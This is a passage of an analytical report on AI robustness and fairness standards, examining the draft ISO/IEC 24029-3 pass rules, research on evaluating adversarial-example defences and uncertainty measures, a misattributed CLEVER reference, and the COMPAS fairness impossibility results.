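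The rest of the 2021 report is far more careful than its definition. ISO/IEC say that a robustness goal has to be well defined, and reject "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" as too vague, since a network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the input. They add that evaluation is case-specific, that tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee anything, and that defences against adversarial examples work only to a certain degree. A researcher would recognise these hedges, but no company has to act on them because the document is a technical report.

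Part 2 of the series covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network. In its introduction, ISO/IEC (2023) also says that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some kind of formal analysis.

The word "any" matters, even though a definition does not oblige a company to do anything, because other documents borrow definitions, often without the explanations around them. An engineer who looks up "robustness" in the vocabulary standard finds it defined as a property that a system either has or lacks.

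### What the 2025 draft adds

The third part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods. SC 42, whose secretariat is the US standards body ANSI, wrote it. The enquiry draft is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is meant to become an international standard, so unlike the 2021 report, it can contain requirements.

ISO/IEC closed the enquiry vote on 28 April 2026. In June its catalogue still listed the document at that stage (40.60) with no result, so the wording below may change before publication.

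The draft takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, including the definition of robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. It then calls this a "general goal" that covers several properties, and begins to narrow it by requiring an organisation to describe its system's domain, the range of inputs the system is supposed to handle. Robustness inside the domain concerns unusual but expected conditions, and robustness outside it concerns conditions the system was not designed for.

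ISO/IEC illustrate this with a speech recognition system for German as spoken in Germany. Its domain includes background noise, cheap microphones and English technical terms. Austrian German is outside the domain, but the organisation can still test the system on it to tell users what to expect. A different mix of inputs can also count as outside the domain. If the designers assumed equal numbers of male and female speakers but 80% of the actual speakers are men, overall performance may change even though each voice is of a kind the system was designed for.

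The draft also defines a narrower property, stability, as producing the same output under "specified perturbations". This wording is relative, but the draft doesn't use it in the general definition of robustness.

An organisation that follows the draft has to state much of what a researcher would state, but the verbs differ:

| What the organisation states | Verb in the draft |
|---|---|
| The intended domain and its relevant attributes | shall |
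| Whether the test concerns conditions inside or outside the domain, and the criteria for unusual conditions or the other domains to test | shall |
| Robustness objectives and the metrics for them | shall |
| The threshold, with a justification | shall |
| A formal description of the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations | should |
| A fixed maximum perturbation in a test against attacks | can |

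The last two rows contain ε, the perturbation size in the research formula. Researchers cannot state their result without it, but the draft only recommends that an organisation describe intensity. An auditor could make a good case that the criteria for unusual conditions are incomplete without a size. Using "shall" to make the description a requirement would settle the matter.

The final clause comes closest to the formula. It describes how an organisation can measure adversarial robustness as the share of inputs the model misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation, which is 1 − A(ε). It omits the caveat that any particular attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the true error rate could be higher.

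The new introduction leaves out Part 2's distinction between demonstrating and proving. A later clause on one group of statistical methods keeps it, noting that these methods are not "sound", meaning they cannot guarantee a result.

### The pass rule

Under the draft, measurements determine whether a system counts as robust. For tests that compare performance under normal and unusual conditions, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. If the measured drop in performance is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property". Three of the draft's five groups of methods have a rule of this form. One uses the drop in performance, and the other two use the failure rate or the probability of a violation.

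The rule requires whoever applies the standard to call a system robust if it stays within a limit that its own organisation chose, without requiring the system to reach any particular level.

Suppose a company tests an image classifier and gets 95% accuracy on clean images, 92% with random noise of a stated type and strength, and 10% under an attack of a stated maximum size. Before the tests, it set the largest acceptable drop in accuracy at five percentage points for both conditions. The classifier passes under noise, where accuracy drops 3 points, but fails under attack, where it drops 85.

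| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| "Robust to this type and strength of noise, with a five-point threshold" | Yes, for images like those in the test |
| "Robust to noise" | No, the company did not test other types or greater strengths |
| "Robust to attacks" | No, nine in ten images failed |
| "Robust" | No, the verdict covers one property at a time |
| "Accurate enough to use in noisy conditions" | No, the rule concerns the drop and not the level |

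The most important qualification in the rule is "along that property", and it is easy to drop. A sales brochure that called this classifier "robust according to ISO/IEC 24029-3" would omit it and mislead buyers who worry about attackers.

A company could also avoid the embarrassing result by not testing attacks at all. The draft makes this harder by treating adversarial robustness as part of robustness inside the domain. It requires the organisation to identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness, and to test meaningful combinations of perturbations. But the organisation decides which perturbations its system is likely to encounter. If it argues that attackers have no access to the system, the auditor has to judge that argument without a list to check it against.

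Because the rule considers only the drop in accuracy, it can favor the less accurate classifier. With a five-point threshold, a classifier that falls from 60% to 58% passes, while one that falls from 99% to 93% fails, although it is right far more often in both conditions. A small drop in accuracy can also be a large proportional increase in errors. In the example, noise raises errors per 1,000 images from 50 to 80, a 60% increase.

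The rule also doesn't account for sampling error. Suppose the company used only 200 images, and its classifier got 190 right without noise and 184 with it. If the noise made ten correct answers wrong and four wrong answers right, a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The system passes because the measured drop is three points, though the true drop could easily be above five. With 5,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would be about 2.3 to 3.7 points, and the company could be confident that the true drop was below five.

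On this point the draft is weaker than the 2021 report, in which an "appropriate statistical test" was to determine whether a model was robust enough. The draft mentions confidence intervals, but in an example about retraining a model on resampled data. A company can calculate a confidence interval for its own test, but the pass rule does not require one.

The organisation also has some freedom over when it sets the threshold. It should normally do so when the project begins, but if it doesn't, it has to set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". This is sensible in a new field, where nobody may know in advance what is achievable, but it also lets a company test its model before deciding what threshold the model must meet. The main safeguard is the written justification. If a company chose an 86-point threshold because its classifier loses 85 points under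 attack, an auditor who reads the justification should see that the threshold was chosen so the classifier would pass, but a choice of six points instead of five would be much harder to challenge.

SC 42 may also have to fix the rule's wording. The rule describes the drop as the difference between data inside and outside the domain, but elsewhere the draft puts background noise and adversarial examples inside the domain, so the rule does not quite cover them. The drafters evidently meant it to, since the draft uses both noise and attacks to illustrate this kind of test.

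### Other levels that providers set

A fixed threshold would be hard to defend, because the harm from an error varies so much between applications. If a classifier handles 1,000 images a day and a tenth of them are noisy, a three-point drop in accuracy on the noisy images adds three errors a day. Nobody will care about those errors in an app that sorts holiday photos, but they could be intolerable in a car's braking system.

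The European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, deals with harm directly but also leaves the acceptable level open. Its scope requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels". JTC 21 sent the draft to enquiry in May 2026, and the comment period in Greece ran from 7 May to 30 June.

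The draft defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. It has one process for setting criteria for the risk that remains after the provider has taken precautions, and another for the overall remaining risk. Informative annexes discuss fundamental rights and the objective evidence behind the criteria. A provider that follows the draft should be able to explain why it accepts, say, three additional errors a day. That explanation would be a much better basis for a robustness threshold than habit.

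CEN-CENELEC also state the document's limit in its scope, which is normative, so nobody can take conformity with prEN 18228 as evidence that the system meets a common European level of safety. The draft also has a better approach to "performance", which it defines as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A note adds that evaluators assess performance in the context of use. The note is informative, but it puts this condition next to the term, whereas the ISO/IEC definition of robustness uses "any circumstances".

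Accuracy raises the same problem. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how many decisions the word "appropriate" in Article 15 leaves to the provider, who has to select metrics, decide how to balance them, choose test data and set a threshold. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC makes clear that "accuracy" in the Act means a system's ability to do its task, not the statistical measure of the same name.

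The main example is melanoma, a rare skin cancer. If 2 in 1,000 people in a test have it, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is 99.8% accurate and useless. It would also fully satisfy the robustness pass rule, because neither noise nor an attack can change its answer. The ISO/IEC draft guards against this by requiring metrics appropriate to the task. One such metric is recall, the share of actual melanomas that the program finds, which would be zero even without noise or an attack.

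The threshold depends on how people use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a program that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should perform better than dermatologists, while worse performance might be acceptable in one that supports general practitioners. "As good as a human" could mean as good as the average doctor or as good as the best one. They also ask how a provider should account for measurement uncertainty when setting a threshold, which the robustness rule does not specify.

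The Act does make providers document these choices. They must name and justify their metrics and report expected accuracy, including for the specific groups of people on whom they intend to use the system. An authority can question all of this later, but in most cases the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so its choices may go unchallenged until after the system is on the market.

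JTC 21 is still deciding where to put the European requirements for accuracy and robustness. According to DIN's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework*, the committee began a separate project for robustness, prEN 18229-5, on 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for the accuracy project, prEN 18229-4. The older prEN 18229-2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" in the DIN catalogue, with a draft dated January 2027, but its abstract now describes transparency. JTC 21 seems to be splitting up the subjects, though this isn't stated in the catalogue. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part will not be specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a common numerical threshold.

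### Can a standard for every sector do better?

Tamponi and colleagues think that the general approach is the problem. In their view, assessing robustness first requires answering two questions: "robustness of what" (which aspect of performance has to stay stable) and "robustness to what" (which perturbations the system has to withstand). The answers depend on the use case, the data and the model. A standard that leaves these questions open places a heavy burden of interpretation on providers and lets them make arbitrary choices.

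Two studies of medical image classifiers used the same broad type of neural network but tested different kinds of robustness. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue images and tested six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The researchers trained that model on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, to see whether it still worked for a different population. Both studies measured how well the classifier separated ill from healthy patients before and after the attack or change of population, but a good result in one would be almost no evidence about the risk in the other.

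The comparison is persuasive because the two cases are so similar. If two disease detectors need such different tests, a hiring tool and a traffic camera can hardly share one. But a general standard could still be useful. Both groups of researchers could have followed the ISO/IEC draft, which would have required them to write down their domain, the conditions they tested and a threshold.

In November 2025, a month before the draft's date, Tamponi and colleagues wrote that they expected Part 3 to be too general. The draft answers part of their criticism, because it requires an organisation to specify at least roughly what its system is robust to. Other parts still apply, because the draft covers only neural networks and doesn't list the perturbations relevant to particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues also call the 2021 technical report a harmonised standard, which overstates its status.

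Tamponi and colleagues find the Joint Research Centre's position contradictory. The Centre wants a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary, but it also wants the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". In its request, the Commission allows more variety and expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with more detailed ones for each domain, supported by a repository of methods.

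The best reply to them is that uniform thresholds don't suit such different uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that such thresholds "cannot work" for accuracy, and the same reasoning applies to robustness. A five-point limit would be too strict for some systems and dangerously lax for others. It would also give companies a reason to design for the official number even when they could do better.

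More specific standards may narrow the range. DIN invited comments from 10 April to 10 June 2026 on prEN 18281, a draft standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. But these systems process both holiday photos and tumour scans, so the drafters would still struggle to justify one pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards for particular tasks will give explicit guidance on risks that depend on the context.

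This reply justifies leaving the threshold to the provider, but not omitting the conditions needed to interpret the result. A standard that covers every sector could still require the provider to state the type and maximum size of each perturbation, the number of test examples and the confidence interval, and to publish the properties its system failed alongside those it passed. An auditor could check each of these without knowing anything about the sector.

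SC 42 could still make some of these changes to 24029-3 when it deals with the comments from the enquiry. The simplest would be to change the "should" on intensity to "shall". The definition would have to be changed separately, because it comes from ISO/IEC 22989. According to ISO, the committee had two amendments to that standard under way in June 2026. One, on generative AI, had already been through its enquiry. The other was at an early stage and would be a better opportunity to replace "any circumstances" with "specified circumstances".

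## Robustness tests: a draft standard compared with the papers behind it

A company that has chosen a sensible threshold still needs a test that measures robustness. The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes about a dozen such tests, and its bibliography lists ten research papers. The drafters kept several of the researchers' warnings but missed others, and once credited a method to a paper that presents a different one.

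### Attacks that miss the weakness

The last clause of the draft covers adversarial robustness in two sentences, both of which use the verb "can", and cites no research. ISO/IEC give the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation as the measure, then list ways to create the perturbations: the Fast Gradient Sign Method, Projected Gradient Descent and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis".

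The first two methods use the model's gradient, which describes how the output would change if each input value changed slightly. Software can follow the gradient towards a perturbation that makes the model fail, taking one step with the first method and many small steps with the second. The drafters do not explain how mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would produce a perturbation.

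A search can miss the worst perturbation, so a poor search makes the model look more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed they held up against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model's design left attackers without a useful gradient for finding harmful perturbations, although those perturbations still existed. The researchers used attacks that compensated for this and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the inventors had set. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial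 examples and did not obfuscate its gradients. The better of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, when the attacker could change each pixel value by about 3%.

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published advice for testers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn against using the fast gradient sign method as the only attack, since nobody intended it as a strong one and many defences withstand it almost perfectly. They consider projected gradient descent a useful starting point, at least when the limit applies to each pixel, but say the tester has to adapt it to the defence. A test without adapted attacks is, in their words, "of very limited utility". The draft lists both methods without this advice, so a company could run only the weaker one and still follow the clause.

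The difference can be large. In an invented example with the same maximum perturbation throughout, a one-step attack makes a model misclassify 150 of 1,000 images, a many-step attack 400, and an attack adapted to the model's defence 900. Each result would be valid under the clause, so the same model could have an error rate of 15%, 40% or 90%.

Testing a defence with attacks adapted to it does not prove that it is robust either. Almost no new defences came with such tests in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took 13 of these defences from leading conferences and defeated them all with existing techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without changing it enough to suit their own. The researchers chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so they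 are not a random sample, and "defeated" means that accuracy fell well below the published figure, not always to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, which would make it hard to write into a standard. Later work weakens this conclusion. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack to suit each defence. The paper reports results on 24 defences, comparing the tool with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that many researchers use. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten models, and its attacks were about as strong or stronger for the rest. Part of adaptive testing can therefore be automated, but a fixed set of attacks can still miss many adversarial examples.

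The result of a robustness test depends on the software used to run the attack as well as on which attack is chosen. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks together. The same many-step attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes these evaluations as particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. Two laboratories could therefore follow the draft, use projected gradient descent on the same model, and get different results.

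The fixed maximum perturbation is another weakness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that the ranking of defences depends on the maximum the tester picks. When they varied it, 17 defences moved at least five places in a CIFAR-10 ranking. All ten models in a ranking on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, moved at least two. They recommend reporting accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes. If a company sets its own threshold, readers could then also see how accuracy changes just beyond it.

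SC 42 could not turn this research directly into a requirement, because deciding whether a tester has adapted an attack well enough takes expert judgement, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass every item on their own checklist. But an auditor could check some of the items from the test report. Many-step attacks should do better than one-step attacks, a larger perturbation should fool the model more often, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. If any of these does not hold, the test is probably flawed. The standard could require companies to report these checks along with the attack software and its settings.

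### Confidence as a sign of robustness

In another clause, ISO/IEC describe two ways to measure a model's uncertainty and treat low uncertainty as a sign of robustness. The first is Shannon entropy, for which they cite a 2020 theoretical paper by Mingyong Zhou. For a model that gives one answer the probability p and the other 1 − p, the entropy in bits is:

> H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

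It is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one answer and 1 when it considers both equally likely. According to the draft, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness. Applied to a model that sorts scans into "ill" and "healthy", the formula gives:

| Probability of "ill" / "healthy" | Entropy | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.08 bits | Right | Wrong |
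| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.08 bits | Wrong | Right |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.97 bits | Right | Wrong |

The formula does not include the correct answer, so the entropy is the same whether the model is right or wrong. An attacker who turns the first row into the second reverses the diagnosis without changing the entropy. Testers create such errors on purpose. For example, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking adversarial examples that a substitute model has "strongly classified as a wrong class" and checking whether they also fool the real model.

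Entropy also doesn't measure how quickly the output changes when the input does. Suppose network A gives the right answer a probability of 99% but loses ten percentage points for each 1% change in the pixels, while network B gives it 60% but loses one point for the same change. An attacker would have to change the pixels by about 5% to push A below even odds, and by 10% to do the same to B. B therefore withstands about twice the perturbation, even though its entropy is twelve times A's.

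The second measure is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, usually during training. In the Monte Carlo version, the tester keeps it on, runs the same input many times and measures how much the answers vary. Under the draft, a model is "considered robust" if the variance is low and the predictions are relatively stable for most inputs.

The cited paper, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* by Gal and Ghahramani (2016), argues mathematically that the spread of the answers approximates how unsure the model is. In one experiment, the researchers gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1, and the answers varied widely around the point where the network began to read it as a 5. High variance was a useful signal in that case, but the paper does not show that low variance means robustness. It also warns that a model can be uncertain even when it gives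 an answer a high probability, and that warning applies to the draft's advice on entropy too.

Dropout varies the network and keeps the input the same, whereas a robustness test does the opposite. The draft defines stability in terms of perturbations of the input, so by its own definition the variance across dropout runs does not measure stability. The draft's only caveat about the method is how much computing it requires.

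The clause's pass rule compares a critical probability with the probability that the network violates a robustness property. Neither 0.08 bits nor a variance is such a probability, and the draft gives no way to convert them into one, so a company that relied on either measure could not apply the rule.

Both measures would make more sense in the part of the draft that covers systems that hand over to a human operator in unusual conditions. A model whose uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs can trigger the handover. The company would then have to test how often the model detects its own errors, which requires the correct answers.

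### A bound credited to the wrong paper

A better measure takes into account both how far the model is from changing its answer and how quickly it can get there. Let g(x₀) be the lead of the model's chosen answer over a rival at the input x₀, and let L be the steepest slope of that lead anywhere within a distance R. Then the model keeps preferring its answer to this rival under any perturbation smaller than:

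> β = min(g(x₀) / L, R)

With a lead of 2 and a steepest slope of 4, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can put the rival ahead, so 0.5 is a lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because it proves that a perturbation of its size is enough.

L is hard to calculate for a large network, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating it. For each image, they measure the slope at 512,000 random points, in 500 batches of 1,024, and keep the steepest value from each batch. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope overall. They call the resulting bound the CLEVER score. If the sampling misses the steep places, the estimate of L is too low and the score is too high. In the example, an estimated slope of 1 instead of 4 would raise the bound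 from 0.5 to 2.

ISO/IEC describe this method in the draft but cite a different paper for it, a 2022 publication on a score called SMART. The draft's description is almost word for word the SMART paper's sentence explaining CLEVER, an existing method used there for comparison. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of research on such slopes, credits the method to Weng and colleagues.

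SMART works quite differently. The tester runs several attacks on a model and mixes the adversarial examples with clean ones. An index then measures how well the classes separate, first with the correct labels (M₀) and then with the model's labels (M₁):

> SMART = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 − M₁/M₀))

The result describes a whole dataset and gives no lower bound for any individual image. It also depends on the attacks used, whereas CLEVER uses none. This test's developers tried it on small networks with handwritten digits and on six networks with CIFAR-10, and found that it broadly agreed with CLEVER and with attack results. An engineer who followed the draft's reference would therefore build a different test from the one the draft describes, and might report a lower bound that the test does not provide.

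The mistaken reference also makes it harder for readers to find the evidence on how well CLEVER works. Weng and colleagues tested it on 11 networks and compared its scores with the sizes of the perturbations that attacks had found. On two large ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, the score was below the perturbation size for at least 96% of images, as a lower bound should be. On a third, Inception-v3, it was too high for up to 25% of images, though usually only slightly.

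The result was worse for one of their small networks, a handwritten-digit classifier they had modified in the hope of making it more robust. An attack aiming for the least likely answer fooled it with an average perturbation of 2.35. The average CLEVER score for the same images and target was 3.31, so the supposed lower bound was about 40% above a perturbation known to work. For the original network, the score was 1.26 and the attack needed 2.38. Going by CLEVER, the modification made the network 2.6 times as robust, but at least part of that gain was an error, and the attack needed a slightly smaller perturbation than it had on the original.

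ISO/IEC recommend using such scores to compare models and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness". This is the best caveat in the clause, and it keeps a company from presenting an estimate as a guarantee. But in the example above, comparing models by their scores would also have been misleading. Companies would be safer if the draft also told them to check the score against attacks.

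*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) raised a more basic objection: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Its example adds a step to a network that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels. The output is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat parts. Random sampling almost always hits the flat parts, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, with no warning to the user, although an attacker can fool the network nearly as easily as before. A computer's own rounding can have the same effect, for example when part of a network is so close to its maximum that the slope rounds to zero.

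Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that the score is meant for people who know how the network processes its input and can therefore leave out the rounding when calculating the slope. They tested this on one network with 100 ImageNet images, reducing the colour depth from eight bits to three. Against the model's second choice, the score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 instead of rising sharply, so the correction worked in this case.

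The two sides are closer than they seem, because Goodfellow had already accepted that users might get reasonable estimates if they knew what was hiding the slope and could remove it. His objection still applies when nobody has noticed the problem, which may well be the case for a company that buys a model from a supplier. The reply also doesn't make the estimate a guarantee. The SMART paper mentions both the objection and the reply, so the drafters could have found them in the source they cited. They kept the word "estimation" but left out the condition that the user must know how the network handles its input.

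### Sampling for rare failures

The draft is more accurate about methods that estimate how often a model fails. ISO/IEC cite Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) for a simulation that generates rare failures and checks whether their probability is below a critical level, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) for multi-level splitting.

Researchers need special techniques because simple random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. If a million tests find no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million.

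Multi-level splitting reaches rare failures in stages. The tester first finds inputs on which the model's lead shrinks a little, then searches near those for inputs on which it shrinks further, and so on until the model fails. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

> P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the estimated probability is one in a billion. With 1,000 samples per stage, the tester needs about 9,000 samples, where simple random testing would need billions. But the search can miss a small weak spot far from the inputs that looked promising in the first stages, and the estimate will then be too low. The drafters are therefore right to warn that these methods cannot guarantee a result.

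They are less careful when they write that such methods "can explore the entire input space". A program can sample from anywhere in that space but will test almost none of it. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images.

A low probability of failure also offers less protection against attacks than against accidents. A classifier that handles a million noisy images a day and fails on one in a billion will fail about once every 1,000 days, which may be acceptable. But an attacker who finds the same weak spot can use it every day, because attackers choose their perturbations deliberately. The draft would be clearer if it limited this group of methods to accidental perturbations, or required a separate attack test wherever attackers are a concern.

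### Hedges that survived

The draft contains more qualifications than the clauses on attacks and uncertainty might suggest:

| Method | Hedge in the draft | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated lower bound | Compare models, do not use alone | Recommendation |
| Curvature of the model's outputs | Compare models, do not use alone | Recommendation |
| Reachability (whether a system can end up in certain states) | Use only when there are few enough possible outputs, with enough test sequences | Recommendation |
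| Sampling for rare failures | No guarantee | Statement |
| Cross-validation | Only a rough estimate | Statement |
| Entropy and dropout variance | None about whether they measure robustness | – |
| Attacks with a fixed maximum perturbation | None | – |

None of these hedges is a requirement, so a company could publish a curvature score as proof of robustness and still claim conformity, although it would be ignoring a clear recommendation. The draft sets no pass mark for these scores, but two of the recommendations appear where the other groups of methods have their pass rules, which gives them more weight than a note would have.

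The clause on curvature becomes more certain within a paragraph. It draws on a 2024 paper by Sekmen and Bilgin and the idea that a robust model's outputs form a simple, gently curved shape. The drafters begin with a condition about the data and write that "it can be argued" that simpler means more robust. Three sentences later, they call curvature "a direct method to assess robustness". They then withdraw much of that claim by recommending that curvature be used only for comparison.

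Cross-validation, which the draft presents with a fair warning, measures how much a model depends on its training data. The tester trains the model several times on different parts of the data and compares the results. This does not show what noise or an attacker would do to the finished model, so the draft's remark that low variability "suggests that the model is robust" needs the same kind of limit as the invented finding about noisy images.

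The tests for language models are among the best in the draft. ISO/IEC cite CheckList for these, a method by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) that makes specific changes to sentences. A tester might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typos, or add a web address to the end of a message, and count how often the answer changes. If swapping letters changes the answer in 4% of cases, the failure rate for that kind of typo is 4%. The company knows which change it has tested and does not need the correct answers. But a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the typo also passes, so these tests need to be paired with an ordinary accuracy test.

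### Formal methods and the people behind the series

Part 2 of the series, which ISO/IEC published in August 2023, is the international standard on formal methods. Unlike sampling, a correct formal proof rules out every harmful perturbation up to a given size, including those that no attack has found. The Part 3 draft refers to Part 2 throughout and presents the two approaches as complementary.

Proofs also have limits. In 2018, Weng and colleagues noted that checking a single input on a network of a few hundred neurons could take hours. Carlini and colleagues added that a proof usually covers only the specific inputs checked and gives no assurance about others. A company can address the second limit by combining the two approaches in the series, proof and statistics. If it proves that its model is robust on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen images, it can estimate that the share for similar images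 is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%.

It is harder to find out who wrote these texts. ISO/IEC gave responsibility for Part 3 to SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, but the draft does not name an editor. StandICT.eu's catalogue page, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI*, lists Patrick Bezombes of France as "convenor" but does not specify the group, and a convenor does not necessarily edit the text. A researcher who spots the wrong reference for CLEVER has no named editor to write to and has to go through a national standards body.

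There may still be time to correct the draft. ISO/IEC began the Part 3 project on 22 August 2023, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), the British edition of the enquiry draft, came out on 2 February 2026. The enquiry vote on Part 2 ended on 4 October 2022, according to its draft (ISO, 2022), and ISO/IEC published it about ten months later. At the same pace, Part 3 would appear around the end of February 2027. Until then the committee can change any of the sentences discussed here, and corrections that members requested in their enquiry comments should be the easiest to make.

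## Bias: incompatible measures of fairness become a duty to manage unwanted bias

Better testing cannot settle some disagreements about bias, because a model can treat two groups equally by one reasonable measure and unequally by another. In 2016 researchers proved that an imperfect system cannot avoid this conflict when the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than in the other. Standards committees have since had to decide whether to tell companies about the conflict, and who should choose between the measures.

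### Why the measures conflict

The proof grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported that among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

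Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to show that both claims could be true. The argument needs four quantities:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate | Share of a group who reoffend |
| PPV | Positive predictive value | Share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend |
| FPR | False positive rate | Share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating |
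| FNR | False negative rate | Share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating |

In a group of N people, p(1 − FNR)N get a correct high-risk rating and (1 − p)FPR × N get a wrong one. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct high-risk ratings is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take an invented program with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people:

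| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 700 | 280 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 175 | 70 |
| Non-reoffenders | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in group B. If a high-risk rating meant 12 months in prison and a low-risk rating meant none, non-reoffenders in group A would serve 2.1 months on average, and those in group B about half a month.

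The developer can choose which measure will be unequal:

| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Result (group A, group B) |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | FPR | 17.5% and 4.4% |
| PPV and FPR | FNR | 82.5% and 30% |
| FPR and FNR | PPV | 80% and 50% |

The second option brings group A's false positive rate down to group B's, but the program then misses 825 of the 1,000 reoffenders in group A. Chouldechova found a similar problem in the Florida data, where this option would have raised the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%. The paper suggests the third option may be better, at least in some cases.

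The recorded reoffending rates in Florida were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These figures may be biased, because the data cannot include crimes for which the police never identified anyone. Chouldechova warns that the comparison could mislead if reoffenders in one group are more likely to be caught. The formula would still hold for the recorded rates, but those might not reflect how often each group reoffended.

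Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. The average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not have it should also be the same in both groups.

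The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not, then:

> px + (1 − p)y = p

If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the program never errs or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as well as to software.

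Yes-or-no ratings allow one more exception. A program that never wrongly rates anyone high-risk has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, even if it misses 30% of reoffenders in each. Few real programs avoid wrong high-risk ratings entirely.

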